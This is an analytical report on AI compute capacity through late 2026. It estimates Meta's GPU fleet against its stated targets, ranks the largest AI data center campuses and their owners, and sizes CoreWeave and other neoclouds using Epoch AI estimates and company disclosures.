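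In March 2024, Meta (2024) presented two clusters of 24,576 H100s each, one of which was training its language model Llama 3. According to Meta (2025), a later history of the company's infrastructure, engineers sized each cluster to use all the power in one data center building, typically in the low tens of megawatts. At Epoch AI's figure of about 1,450 watts per H100, 24,576 chips would need about 36 megawatts, which is consistent with that range.

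For the next cluster, Meta emptied five production data centers and filled them with 129,000 H100s within months. By the same calculation, each building would need about 37 megawatts. Epoch AI dates this cluster to late 2024 but can't tell whether Meta merged the two earlier ones into it. If all three were separate, they had about 178,000 H100s in total, roughly half of the 350,000 that Meta planned to have by the end of that year. Adding up announced clusters would therefore have greatly underestimated Meta's fleet.

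### The plan for 350,000 H100s

In the best-known comparison between Meta's plans and an outside estimate, the estimate looks about a third too low. Epoch AI describes Meta's January 2024 announcement as a plan to buy 340,000 Hoppers that year, while Omdia estimated that Meta bought 224,000.

Much of this gap may come from treating Meta's total stock of H100s as one year's purchases. In its March 2024 announcement, Meta said that by the end of the year its infrastructure would "include 350,000 NVIDIA H100 GPUs", which would cover those it had bought in 2023. The Next Platform took the 350,000 as deliveries in 2024, added Omdia's estimate for 2023, and calculated that Meta would have enough H100s for twenty clusters of 24,576, or about 490,000. That implies Meta bought roughly 140,000 in 2023. If Meta wanted a total of 350,000, it needed only about 210,000 more in 2024, slightly fewer than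 Omdia's 224,000.

Epoch AI's estimates fit a total of 490,000 H100s better than 350,000. Epoch AI estimates that Meta accounted for 11% of Nvidia's data-center revenue in 2024, which would mean it bought about 310,000 Hoppers that year. Epoch AI puts all of Meta's Nvidia chips at the end of 2024 at 603,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 448,000 to 804,000. With 490,000 H100s, Meta would need another 110,000 H100e from other Nvidia chips to reach the median, or about 350,000 A100s. With 350,000 H100s, it would need 250,000 H100e, or about 800,000 A100s, which is hard to believe.

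| | If 350,000 was the total at the end of 2024 | If 350,000 was purchases in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Hoppers bought in 2024 | about 210,000 | about 350,000 |
| H100s at the end of 2024 | 350,000 | about 490,000 |
| Omdia's 224,000 for 2024 | close | about a third too low |
| Epoch AI's 603,000 H100e of Nvidia chips | probably too high | plausible |

Meta's wording fits the first column better, but Epoch AI could still be right. Meta might have bought more than it planned, including H200s, which weren't in its announcement and each count as one H100e. Epoch AI also suggests that Meta may have bought more Hoppers and fewer Blackwells than it expected, since Blackwell had barely begun to ship by the end of the year. Omdia's count may cover only part of 2024, in which case its full-year figure would be higher and the match with the first column would be partly coincidental.

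### Did Meta reach 600,000 H100-equivalents?

Meta's other target for 2024 was nearly 600,000 H100e across its whole portfolio. Epoch AI notes that its estimate for Meta's Nvidia chips equals this target. But Epoch AI also counts about 220,000 H100e of AMD accelerators, so its total for Meta is about 830,000, well above the target.

Deployment lag could explain the difference. Epoch AI estimates that about 560,000 H100e were running at the end of 2024, with an interval of 368,000 to 778,000, which includes Meta's target of 600,000. Its interval for chips that Meta owned, 658,000 to 1.05 million, is entirely above the target. The target and the estimate agree if Meta was talking about running chips. If Meta meant all the chips it owned, Epoch AI's total looks too high, unless Meta beat its target.

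Converge Digest's *Meta Highlights 600K GPUs, Custom Chips, Next-Gen Fabrics* reports that Wes Bland, a research scientist at Meta, told a conference in 2025 that the fleet exceeded 600,000 H100e. This shows that Meta passed its target, but not that it did so on time. Bland may have been repeating an old milestone, because Epoch AI's estimates imply that Meta had far more by then. The article's headline gives the figure as "600K GPUs", the same confusion of units found in reports about Google's TPUs.

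Meta didn't explain in its announcement how it converted other chips into H100-equivalents, and the method can make a large difference. For example, Meta lists a system of 72 Blackwell GPUs at 360 petaflops (a petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second) in 16-bit arithmetic, or 5 petaflops per chip. That is twice the speed implied by Epoch AI's conversion, because it is the higher speed Nvidia advertises for calculations in which the chip can skip half the numbers. Dividing this speed by an H100's ordinary speed would count each Blackwell as 5 H100-equivalents instead of 2.5.

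### The target of 1.3 million GPUs

In January 2025, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that the company would end the year with more than 1.3 million GPUs. Epoch AI's estimate for the end of 2025 is 2.3 million H100 equivalents (H100e), which measure computing power, so it can't be compared directly with Zuckerberg's count of chips.

To compare the two, we have to estimate how many chips make up Epoch AI's total. Suppose Meta's Nvidia fleet had the typical mix at the end of 2025, about three Hoppers for every two Blackwells:

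- Average power per Nvidia chip: (3 × 1 + 2 × 2.53) ÷ 5 = 1.61 H100e
- Nvidia chips: 1.84 million ÷ 1.61 = about 1.14 million
- AMD chips: fewer than 458,000, because each is faster than an H100

The total is between 1.14 million and 1.6 million GPUs, a range that includes Meta's target. Meta's statements and Epoch AI's estimates agree most closely here, but this is a loose test because the estimates span a wide range. Epoch AI's interval for the Nvidia chips alone is 1.42 to 2.37 million H100e, or about 0.9 to 1.5 million GPUs.

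It also matters whether Zuckerberg meant chips that Meta had bought or chips that were running. Epoch AI estimates that 74% of Meta's computing power was running at the end of 2025. If the same share of its chips was running, that would be 0.85 to 1.2 million GPUs, short of the target. Older GPUs could make up some of the shortfall, because Epoch AI's Nvidia records start in 2022 and so leave out Meta's V100s and earliest A100s. These chips add little computing power, but each counts as one GPU.

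### Prometheus and Hyperion

Since mid-2025, Meta's main announcements about future compute have been in gigawatts. According to Converge Digest's *Meta’s Prometheus and Hyperion Superclusters Aim for Multi-Gigawatts* (2025), Zuckerberg said in July 2025 that Prometheus, in Ohio, would draw more than 1 gigawatt and come online in 2026. That September, Meta said the project was under way. One of Meta's usual groups of data center buildings provides only a small fraction of a gigawatt, so engineers spread Prometheus across several existing buildings, weatherproof tents and neighboring data centers belonging to other companies. In his opening remarks on Meta's July 2026 earnings call, Zuckerberg didn't say whether Prometheus was running.

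If Meta fills Prometheus with Blackwells and a gigawatt refers to IT power, the cluster will provide about 1.21 million H100e, equal to more than half of Meta's entire fleet at the end of 2025. If it refers to the whole facility's power, the cluster will provide 0.7 to 1.1 million. The conversion from power to chips uses Epoch AI's figure of 2,090 watts per Blackwell, which includes computing equipment outside the racks. Meta's own figure supports this, since it says that 72 of its Blackwells draw about 140 kilowatts, or 1,940 watts each.

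Meta expects Hyperion to start coming online in 2028 and says the site will be able to grow to 5 gigawatts. That figure is the site's maximum capacity and doesn't represent chip orders. Dolphin Research's *META (Minutes)* (2026), notes on the July 2026 call, reports that for 2028 and later Meta is preparing data centers and networks first and will decide on servers once demand is clearer. Newer chips will also be available by then, so converting 5 gigawatts at the Blackwell rate wouldn't give a useful estimate.

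Meta also won't be Hyperion's only owner, according to Epoch AI. Outside stakes like this often come from a joint venture or a company set up to finance one project. They don't necessarily include the chips, since one company can own the building while another installs the servers. Epoch AI disregards outside stakes, so it would probably count Hyperion's chips as Meta's either way.

El Paso will also have outside money. In Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), Zuckerberg announced a venture with the investment company BlackRock to develop the site. Meta has good reason to look for partners, since it spent $34.9 billion on capex in the third quarter of 2026 and its free cash flow fell to minus $2.1 billion, according to *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (Gerut, 2026).

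These ventures will make Meta's chip purchases harder to estimate from its capex. When partners pay for buildings, a larger share of Meta's own capex can go to servers, as at Oracle. An analyst who assumed the old share would underestimate how many chips Meta was buying.

In its October results, Meta raised the bottom of its 2026 capex range, which is now $135–145 billion, about twice what it spent in 2025. As a rough guide, Epoch AI's 13% share implies that Meta spent about $25 billion on Nvidia products in 2025, or 35% of its capex. The same fraction of $140 billion, the midpoint of the 2026 range, would be $49 billion, enough for about 2.4 million H100e at the GB200's price. That would roughly double Meta's fleet in a year, not counting chips from AMD or Broadcom. Higher memory prices would reduce the number of H100e Meta could buy, and cheaper computing power from newer chips would increase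 it.

### Compute that Meta rents

Meta has no established cloud business, but it has become a large cloud customer. Epoch AI lists four contracts from 2025, with terms mostly taken from press reports.

| Supplier | Value | Length | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave | $14.2 billion | to the end of 2031 | $2.3 billion |
| Google | $10 billion | six years | $1.6 billion |
| Oracle | about $20 billion, unconfirmed | not reported | $3.3 billion, if six years |
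| Nebius | $3 billion | five years | $0.6 billion |

The four contracts are worth about $47 billion in all, or nearly $8 billion a year. The list may be incomplete. Meta disclosed that it had signed $40 billion of cloud contracts in October 2025 alone, and it's unclear how many of the four contracts are included in that figure.

At Epoch AI's assumed prices of $1.20 to $1.50 per H100e-hour, $7–8 billion a year would rent 530,000 to 760,000 H100e, between a quarter and a third of what Meta owned at the end of 2025. Meta was using much less rented compute at the time. Epoch AI's median estimate is 91,000 H100e, with a 25% chance that none of the contracts had started.

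Meta's $14.2 billion contract with CoreWeave began slowly, judging by CoreWeave's accounts. In the first quarter of 2026, two customers, almost certainly Microsoft and OpenAI, provided 45% and 20% of CoreWeave's revenue of about $2 billion. No other customer provided more than 10%, so Meta paid at most about $200 million, or $800 million at an annual rate, which is about a third of the contract's annual average. Counting the full $14.2 billion as compute in use would have greatly overstated what Meta was using at that point.

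The rented capacity has grown since then. Meta signed another contract with CoreWeave in April 2026, and CoreWeave named Meta as a significant customer in its second-quarter filing. On Meta's July call, its chief financial officer, Susan Li, listed spending on outside clouds among the reasons for higher infrastructure costs but gave no amount. At the end of 2025, Meta had non-cancelable commitments of about $30 billion for 2026, falling to about $20 billion a year by 2029 and 2030. These included many expenses besides cloud computing, so they are only an upper limit on what Meta had agreed to pay for it before the April contract.

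Zuckerberg said on the July call that Meta was also considering selling compute directly and had received many offers "at a significant premium over what we paid for it". According to Dolphin Research, an analyst asked why Meta would sell capacity while buying it from several other companies. Management replied that demand for compute far exceeded supply, and that new data centers earn nothing until they open. Renting from others gives Meta capacity while it builds, and selling could bring in money sooner than some of its own AI products.

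## How large are the biggest AI clusters, and who owns them?

The largest known AI data center is Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, which xAI owns with outside investors. Epoch AI estimated at the end of November 2026 that it had 1.48 million H100e, more than Oracle's entire fleet a year earlier. The clusters that SpaceX and Meta have described each have under 300,000 H100e.

### Clusters, campuses and fleets

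A cluster is a group of accelerators that share one fast network. A campus is a group of neighboring data center buildings, which may contain one cluster or several. A fleet is all the chips a company owns. Epoch AI's site figures are for campuses, and it groups buildings that are usually within 10 kilometers of each other and share a hardware owner or operator, whether or not a network connects them.

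SpaceX described Colossus 2 as a series of clusters in its IPO filing, the S-1. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, the first cluster had about 110,000 GB200s and the second 110,000 GB300s, a newer version of Blackwell. Each cluster provides about 278,000 H100e, less than a fifth of what the campus has now.

A single job may use only part of a cluster. In February 2025, when Colossus 1 had 200,000 GPUs, xAI reported running jobs on more than 150,000 of them. Meta had a cluster of 129,000 H100s, but the largest training run it disclosed in 2025, for its Llama 4 Behemoth model, used 32,000.

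A campus can be split between training and running models, but news reports often treat it as one machine. heise online's *OpenAI, Oracle and Meta in the race for the largest gigawatt supercomputers* describes Oracle and OpenAI as building supercomputers to train AI, and gives Abilene's power as 1.2 gigawatts. That figure covers all eight buildings and their cooling. In March 2026 only two were running, with a quarter of the planned computing power.

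A cluster can also span more than one campus. Microsoft designed its Fairwater data centers to work together over a dedicated network, including two about 700 miles apart in Atlanta and Wisconsin, SiliconANGLE (2025) reported. Spreading the chips out gives Microsoft access to more sources of power. The two sites had about 1.2 million H100e combined by mid-2026, but Epoch AI says companies have so far demonstrated training across campuses only at a smaller scale than their largest runs.

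### The largest sites

The table lists the five largest sites at the end of November 2026, followed by other sites of interest. Figures for Fairwater Wisconsin and the Google campuses come from Epoch AI's June 2026 data. Some chip counts are calculated from H100e.

| Site | Owner | Users | Chips | H100e | IT power | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | xAI and outside investors | xAI, Cursor, Anthropic | about 580,000 GB200s and GB300s | 1,475,000 | 1,246 MW | Running, expanding |
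| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | OpenAI | about 100,000 GB200s and 300,000 GB300s | 1,019,000 | 824 MW | Running |
| New Carlisle, Indiana (Project Rainier) | Amazon | Anthropic | about 1 million Trainium2s, probably some Trainium3s | 818,000 | 1,037 MW | Running, expanding |
| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | Meta | mostly Nvidia | 770,000 | 676 MW | Running |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | Microsoft | probably OpenAI and Microsoft | about 300,000 GB200s | 769,000 | 636 MW | Running |
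| Fairwater Wisconsin | Microsoft | OpenAI and Microsoft | probably Nvidia Blackwell | 450,000 | 2,263 MW planned | Partly running |
| Pryor (North), Oklahoma | Google | Google DeepMind | 130,000–330,000 TPUs, depending on generation | 310,000 | not given | Running |
| Colossus 1, Tennessee | xAI | Anthropic | 150,000 H100s, 50,000 H200s, 30,000 GB200s | 276,000 | 340 MW | Running |
| Goodnight, Texas | Google | Google DeepMind | not given | 120,000; 2 million planned | not given | Partly running |

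Colossus 2's first place is fairly secure. Epoch AI expects its estimates for record-sized sites to be within a factor of 1.3 of the true value 80% of the time, and Colossus 2 leads Abilene by a factor of 1.45. The sites in third, fourth and fifth place are within 7% of each other, so their order is uncertain. Other analysts have ranked the sites differently. *Data Centers 2026*, by datacenterrichness, reports that Epoch AI had New Carlisle as the first site to reach 1 gigawatt, while SemiAnalysis ranked it fourth.

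Chinese sites are much smaller. Alibaba's Zhangbei data center had about 130,000 H100e in January 2026, and Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* lists Huawei's Horinger at 81,000 in November.

Planned sites are harder to rank because owners change their plans. Fairwater Wisconsin would be the largest by power when completed, which is expected in 2028, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*. In October, Epoch AI cut its projection for a site in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, from 3.7 million H100e to 2.3 million and speculatively identified Meta as the owner. In June, it had expected Prometheus to reach 1 million H100e by October, but at the end of November it still estimated 770,000.

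### Stargate Abilene

Oracle owns the chips at Abilene. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) says that Oracle will also own the hardware at the other American Stargate sites, except those in Ohio and Milam County, Texas, where SoftBank will own it.

Estimates of Abilene's capacity in early 2026 were about double what they should have been. Epoch AI had estimated about 510,000 H100e in March, when four buildings looked complete in satellite images. On April 22, Oracle posted that 200 megawatts were operational, enough for only two buildings. Epoch AI then delayed its timeline and now estimates 255,000 H100e for March and 509,000 for late May. Satellite images don't clearly show whether a finished building is still waiting for chips, power or testing.

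Oracle gave a firmer figure in September, when it told investors that it had delivered six of the eight buildings to its customer, with 618 megawatts of capacity. That is exactly six times the 103 megawatts per building that Crusoe had reported, and it implies 764,000 H100e.

The opening dates of Abilene's last two buildings are still estimates. In March, Building 8 looked about as complete as Building 3 had the previous September, and Epoch AI estimated that Building 3 took seven more months to open. At the same pace, Building 8 would open in early November. If neither of the last two buildings is running yet, Abilene ranks fifth instead of second.

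With all eight buildings, the site has about 403,000 chips. The Financial Times reported a similar total of 400,000 GB200s in 2025, but Epoch AI believes three-quarters of the chips are GB300s.

### Project Rainier

Project Rainier is Amazon's program to supply Anthropic with Trainium chips, and its main campus is in New Carlisle, Indiana. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* estimates that seven buildings were running by June 2025, with 300,000 H100e, or about 460,000 Trainium2s. That October, AWS's chief executive said about 500,000 chips were running there, roughly confirming the estimate.

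By the end of 2025, the campus had about 700,000 Trainium2s (470,000 H100e), half of Amazon's total. A second Amazon campus, in Madison County, Mississippi, had about 200,000 H100e, and at least one industry analyst says it also contains Trainiums for Anthropic. If so, the two sites had about 1 million Trainium2s, nearly three-quarters of Amazon's total.

The estimates for 2026 are less certain. Amazon's standard buildings have no visible cooling fans outside, so Epoch AI can't use its usual method of estimating power from cooling equipment. It estimates most opening dates from when the roof was completed, typically adding five months or more. By this method, New Carlisle reached 686,000 H100e in March, or just over 1 million Trainium2s. New Carlisle and the Mississippi site together would then have had almost all of the 1.4 million Trainium2s that Amazon reported in February, leaving few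 for other customers. Amazon may have received many more chips by March, or some of the buildings may have opened later than Epoch AI estimates.

New Carlisle grew to 818,000 H100e in October. Epoch AI lists the chips there as Trainium2s, but the latest two buildings add about 1,040 H100e per megawatt, compared with about 750 for Trainium2. The higher rate matches the one Epoch AI uses for a planned Trainium3 expansion.

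### xAI's fleet

xAI's fleet can be estimated from individual buildings because almost all of it is at Colossus 1 and Colossus 2. Its only other known data center, in Atlanta, reportedly has about 12,000 GPUs.

SpaceX's disclosures support the assumption that the two sites are nearly the whole fleet. In its second-quarter results, SpaceX reported that its total compute capacity was 1.0 gigawatt on March 31, 2026. It wrote in its S-1 that Colossus 1 and 2 together provided "approximately 1.0 gigawatt of compute power". These matching totals leave little capacity for a large third site.

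| Date | What came online | Total H100e |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | 100,000 H100s at Colossus 1 | 100,000 |
| February 2025 | 50,000 more H100s and 50,000 H200s | 200,000 |
| July 2025 | 30,000 GB200s | 276,000 |
| October 2025 | 110,000 GB200s at Colossus 2 | 554,000 |
| April 2026 | 110,000 GB300s | 832,000 |
| June 2026 | 220,000 GB300s | 1,388,000 |
| November 2026 | about 140,000 more Blackwells | 1,751,000 |

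xAI built Colossus 1 in a former Electrolux factory. Data Centre Magazine's *Top 10* says it installed the first 100,000 GPUs in 122 days. The totals in the table are for installed chips. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*, the site's running capacity fell to 209,000 H100e between September and November 2025, while xAI was replacing the cooling equipment, so the full 554,000 was available only from November.

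Most of the chip counts come from xAI or SpaceX, and Epoch AI used satellite images mainly to date them. The S-1 also gives power figures that can be used to check the counts. The first cluster at Colossus 2 had 110,000 GB200s and used 210 megawatts, or about 1,900 watts per chip. A GB200's share of server power is 1,833 watts, so SpaceX seems to have counted only the servers' power. Adding 14% for other computing equipment gives Epoch AI's figure of 239 megawatts of IT power.

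The 1.0 gigawatt figure for March 31 is harder to explain, because the clusters that Epoch AI considers operational by early April add up to about 830 megawatts of IT power, or less when counting only servers. SpaceX may have included some of the chips that Epoch AI dates to June, or used a broader definition of power for the total.

#### Owned, running and rented chips

The later openings suggest that at the end of 2025 xAI had many chips awaiting installation, in addition to the 550,000 H100e that Epoch AI counts. If chips take one quarter to install, Nvidia had by then sold the GB300s that started running in early April, and xAI owned about 830,000 H100e. If they take two quarters, Nvidia had also sold those that started running in June, and xAI owned about 1.4 million H100e.

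This range includes the 1.1 million H100e that xAI would have owned if SpaceX is the customer Nvidia moved into its Hyperscale category. The construction timeline doesn't show who that customer is, but it removes the objection that xAI had too few chips to account for the purchases.

xAI also rents some compute. It trained Grok 2 on 20,000 H100s from Oracle, and may still use them. SpaceX disclosed that its spending on "infrastructure and cloud computing" rose by about $1.8 billion in 2025, but much of that probably went to equipment at its own sites. Epoch AI estimates that xAI had 30,000 to 120,000 H100e outside the two Colossus sites at the end of 2025. Including these, it estimates that 635,000 H100e were available to xAI (90% interval: 587,000 to 787,000).

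#### Outside investors and tenants

Epoch AI disregards the outside investors' stake in Colossus 2, an omission that matters more as the site grows. Colossus 2 had half of xAI's computing power at the end of 2025 and 84% by November 2026. Each 10% of the site's chips that the investors own would reduce xAI's share of the fleet by about 150,000 H100e.

In 2026 SpaceX also began renting out much of its capacity. Quartz (2026) reported in May that Anthropic took all of Colossus 1, which has over 220,000 GPUs. Anthropic also rents part of Colossus 2. Google agreed to rent 110,000 GPUs from October for $920 million a month. If these are Blackwells, they provide about 280,000 H100e. Reflection AI, a smaller model developer, agreed to pay $150 million a month, enough to rent another 45,000 H100e at Google's price.

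That price works out to about $11.50 per GPU-hour, more than three times the $3.30 that SemiAnalysis recorded for long-term GB200 rentals in August 2025. The estimate for Reflection is rough because the contract may include other services, or prices may have risen sharply.

These rentals leave SpaceX with at most about 1.15 million H100e for its own AI work, or two-thirds of its installed total. The actual figure is lower because this one still includes Anthropic's part of Colossus 2. Cursor, a maker of AI coding tools that SpaceX bought in 2026, also develops its models on these chips.

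### How much of the world's compute is at the tracked sites?

*US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reported that Epoch AI was tracking more than 60 sites running or under construction in July 2026. Liang put their capacity at about 12 million H100e, or roughly 27% of the world's deployed AI compute.

The two numbers can't refer to the same chips. If 12 million H100e were 27% of the total, the world would have had 44 million, but chipmakers had sold about 20 million by the end of 2025. Even if sales kept growing at the rate Juniewicz and You measured, the total would have been only about 33 million by the end of June.

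Epoch AI calculated a share of 26% for March 2026 by dividing the 5.2 million H100e at running sites by the 20.2 million sold by the end of 2025, allowing one quarter for installation. The 27% was probably an update of that figure and so excluded unfinished buildings, while the 12 million included them. About 26 million H100e were deployed worldwide in July, so 27% would be about 7 million.

Epoch AI's coverage has since increased:

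| Date | Sites tracked | Estimated share of world compute |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 13, all in the United States | about 15% |
| March 2026 | not given | 26% |
| September 2026 | 86 | 44% |
| December 3, 2026 | 99 at the end of November | 46% (90% interval: 30–79%) |

The first row comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. Epoch AI was adding sites to its database throughout the period, so the rising share doesn't show that compute is becoming more concentrated in large sites. The database mostly leaves out data centers that opened before 2024, and sites under 100 megawatts are easy to miss. The December interval for the tracked sites' share of the world's running compute runs from less than a third to more than three-quarters.

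### Why a company's largest site is a poor guide to its fleet

Google owned the most compute at the end of 2025, but its largest tracked campus was smaller than those of Amazon, Microsoft, xAI and Oracle.

| Owner | Largest tracked site at the end of 2025 | H100e at the site | Share of owner's fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | New Carlisle | 471,000 | 19% |
| Microsoft | Fairwater Atlanta | 388,000 | 11% |
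| xAI | Colossus 2 | 278,000 | 50% |
| Oracle | Abilene | 255,000 | about 25% |
| Google | New Albany, Ohio | 210,000 | 4% |

The figure for Fairwater Atlanta comes from Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta*. The site figures count running chips, while most of the fleet figures also include chips awaiting installation. Excluding the uninstalled chips would raise the percentages, but Google's would still be in single digits.

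Multiplying the size of a company's flagship site by a standard ratio would therefore give a badly wrong estimate of its fleet. xAI's ratio of two to one would have put Google's fleet at 420,000 H100e instead of about 5 million, and Google's ratio would have put xAI's at more than 6 million.

Adding up all of a company's known sites works better, but can still miss most of its chips. Epoch AI's June 2026 data lists 14 Google campuses running by mid-June, with about 1.8 million H100e in total. That is just over a third of what Google already owned at the end of 2025. The rest could be in older or smaller data centers, in buildings Google rents, or still awaiting installation.

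## How many GPUs do CoreWeave and other neoclouds hold?

CoreWeave owned about 520,000 GPUs at the end of 2025, with the computing power of about 850,000 H100s. By the end of September 2026 it was running roughly 900,000 GPUs, equivalent to 1.7 to 1.8 million H100s, judging by the electrical power its data centers used. Epoch AI briefly reviewed the other neoclouds and found none close to CoreWeave in size, but most of them disclose far less than CoreWeave does.

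### What CoreWeave disclosed up to 2024

CoreWeave published year-end GPU counts in the filing for its 2025 stock market listing. Since then it has reported only active power, the capacity of the data centers it operates.

| Date | Active power | GPUs | Origin of the GPU figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2022 | 10 MW | 17,000 | CoreWeave |
| End of 2023 | 70 MW | 53,000 | CoreWeave |
| End of 2024 | 360 MW | 250,000 | CoreWeave |
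| End of 2025 | 850 MW | about 497,000 running | Epoch AI's estimate |
| End of September 2026 | over 1,700 MW | roughly 900,000 running | calculated from power |

The estimate for 2025 starts from CoreWeave's growth in 2024, which works out to 1,472 watts per added GPU. Epoch AI treats this as the power needed for a Hopper, because 95% of the GPUs Nvidia sold in 2024 were Hoppers and CoreWeave didn't deploy Blackwells until early 2025.

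The same figure of 1,472 watts per H100 also fits 2023. CoreWeave's 2022 fleet used only 588 watts per GPU, so it must have included many older and smaller chips. Epoch AI assumes that the company retired half of them in 2023, which freed 5 megawatts and left 65 megawatts for new H100s, enough for about 44,200. With the 8,500 older GPUs still in service, the total would be 52,700, close to the 53,000 that CoreWeave reported.

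### From 850 megawatts to 520,000 GPUs

CoreWeave added 490 megawatts in 2025, more than half of it in the last quarter. To turn that into GPUs, Epoch AI has to guess how many were Blackwells, which need more power. It assumes that CoreWeave bought Hoppers, B200s and B300s in the same proportions as Nvidia's other customers outside China. The calculation is roughly:

- Power per GPU: 1,472 watts for a Hopper, 2,080 for a B200 and 2,258 for a B300
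- Average for the GPUs added in 2025: about 1,980 watts
- GPUs added: 490 megawatts ÷ 1,980 watts = about 247,000
- GPUs running at the end of 2025: about 497,000, equal to 781,000 H100e

CoreWeave also had chips that did not yet have power. It planned to double its capacity to about 1.7 gigawatts in 2026, and its capex guidance implied that 145 to 200 megawatts of the new capacity would arrive in the first quarter. Epoch AI assumes that CoreWeave buys GPUs about five weeks before it needs them, since a GPU costs at least $30,000 and earns nothing in storage. On that assumption, at the end of December the company would have held the chips for about 40% of the first quarter's expansion, or 58 to 80 megawatts, which is about 27,000 to 37,000 Blackwells.

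Epoch AI's median estimate including these chips is 520,000 GPUs (90% interval: 507,000 to 534,000), or 852,000 H100e. Its methodology lists the added chips as 79,000 GPUs, but that figure is probably in H100e, because adding 79,000 GPUs would bring the total to about 576,000.

CoreWeave's later results support the assumption about the first quarter. According to The Energy Mag, CoreWeave added nearly 500 megawatts in the second quarter of 2026 and ended June with 1.5 gigawatts, so it must have had just over 1 gigawatt at the end of March, up about 150 megawatts or slightly more from December.

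The mix of chips is less certain than the narrow interval suggests. Epoch AI estimates that CoreWeave gained about 530,000 H100e in 2025. It would have gained 550,000 to 600,000 if all 490 megawatts had powered Blackwells, or about 450,000 if half had powered Hoppers. Either mix would change the estimated size of the whole fleet by about 10% at most.

### The revenue check

Epoch AI tested its count of CoreWeave's GPUs by calculating what the fleet should have earned in 2025. It assumed that Hoppers rented for $2 an hour and Blackwells for $3, and that customers rented them 80% of the time. The result was $4.93 billion, close to CoreWeave's actual revenue of $5.1 billion.

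Most of that revenue would have come from GPUs that CoreWeave had already disclosed. The 250,000 it had at the start of the year would have earned about $3.5 billion (250,000 × 8,760 hours × 80% × $2). Many of the new GPUs arrived too late in the year to earn much. A very large error is therefore unlikely, but this check provides little information about the chips CoreWeave added in the last quarter.

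A second check, based on power capacity, no longer works. Epoch AI multiplied CoreWeave's 850 megawatts by 864 H100e per megawatt, its March 2026 estimate for Abilene, and got 734,000 H100e. It has since revised Abilene's figures, and the current ratio of about 1,240 would give more than 1 million. The two fleets shouldn't have had the same ratio anyway, because Abilene has only Blackwells, while at least half of CoreWeave's GPUs were Hoppers.

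### CoreWeave in 2026

CoreWeave had over 1.7 gigawatts of active power at the end of September 2026, according to *CoreWeave's $2.1B in Customer Advances Topped Its Operating Cash Flow* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026). It reached its original year-end target three months early and now expects to finish the year with over 1.85 gigawatts.

If CoreWeave filled the 850 megawatts it had added since December with Blackwells, it installed 380,000 to 410,000 of them, or 0.95 to 1.03 million H100e. It would then have had about 1.75 million H100e running, roughly as many as xAI had two months later. It probably owned more, because it brought forward deliveries in the third quarter and exceeded its capex forecast.

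CoreWeave's contracted power, the total it has secured for current and future data centers, is much larger than its active power. CoreWeave's *Q3 2025 Earnings Call* (2025) put it at 2.9 gigawatts in September 2025, and it rose to over 4.6 gigawatts a year later. About 2.9 gigawatts of that later total is not yet active, and could power about 3.5 million H100e of Blackwells. But a contract for power doesn't include chips, and CoreWeave will probably use much of that capacity for later generations. More than 1.3 gigawatts of its contracted power is outside the United States, including in India, Indonesia and Spain. Global Data Center Hub warns that grid connections and permits could delay the projects in India and Indonesia.

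Revenue has become a worse guide to the size of CoreWeave's fleet since prices started to rise. CoreWeave's revenue grew by 42% between the second and third quarters of 2026, while its active power grew by about 13%. Some of the difference arose because data centers that opened in the spring earned income for the full third quarter. But managers also said that CoreWeave had raised prices by about 25% in July and another 10% later in the quarter. Dividing the new revenue by 2025 prices would therefore overestimate the number of GPUs.

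### Nebius, Nscale, Lambda and Crusoe

The other large neoclouds describe their size in different ways, and few of their figures count installed chips.

| Company | Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Nebius | 800 megawatts to 1 gigawatt by the end of 2026 | Planned connected power |
| Nebius | 4 gigawatts | Contracted power, mostly not yet in use |
| Nscale | about 200,000 GB300s | Planned deliveries to Microsoft, announced in 2025 |
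| Lambda | 18,000 GPUs | Reported rental to Nvidia in 2025 |
| Crusoe | about 400,000 GPUs at Abilene | Chips that Oracle owns |

Nebius, an Amsterdam company that grew out of the Russian internet group Yandex, gives the most detail. Rivkin's *Nebius Group (NASDAQ:NBIS)* lists its target for connected power, and ServerNews' *+571 % к выручке за год, капзатраты $40–$45 млрд* (2026) reports that it has 4 gigawatts under contract. ServerNews adds that some of the capacity Nebius rents from other data center companies, including later phases of its New Jersey site, has been delayed to the first half of 2027.

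Judging by its revenue, Nebius was running roughly 310,000 to 410,000 H100e in the third quarter of 2026, around a fifth of CoreWeave's running fleet. Its revenue that quarter was $981 million, or $3.9 billion at an annual rate. According to The Energy Mag, Nebius' contracts for 2026 capacity are usually worth about $12 million per megawatt per year, which implies about 330 megawatts. Converting that to H100e at the rates for Nvidia fleets gives the range above. The true figure could be well outside this range if Nebius' average price was different.

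Nscale, a British company, announced in October 2025 that it would supply Microsoft with about 200,000 GB300s at sites in the United States and Europe. The chips would provide about 500,000 H100e, but the schedule ran into 2027, so these figures don't measure Nscale's existing fleet.

The public GPU counts for Lambda cover single contracts. The Information reported in September 2025 that Nvidia would rent 18,000 GPUs from Lambda. Two months later, Lambda announced a deal to provide Microsoft with tens of thousands. Lambda has other customers, so neither number is its total GPU count.

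Crusoe rents out GPUs from its own cloud and also builds data centers for other companies. The number most often linked to Crusoe, about 400,000 GPUs at Abilene, comes from its construction business.

These companies were probably much smaller than CoreWeave at the end of 2025, judging by an outside estimate that CoreWeave was bigger than its next 15 competitors combined. The gap may have changed since then, as Nebius alone spent $15.4 billion on equipment and other long-lived assets in the first nine months of 2026.

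### How the same chips get counted twice

The error can be large. A ranking of neoclouds by gigawatts could credit Crusoe with the whole 1.2-gigawatt Abilene site, more power than CoreWeave had at the end of 2025, although Oracle owns the GPUs and OpenAI uses them. Adding the capacity of all three companies would then count the site's 1 million H100e three times.

CoreWeave owns its GPUs but rents many of its buildings from companies such as Core Scientific, a former bitcoin miner. The two companies' megawatt figures therefore partly cover the same servers.

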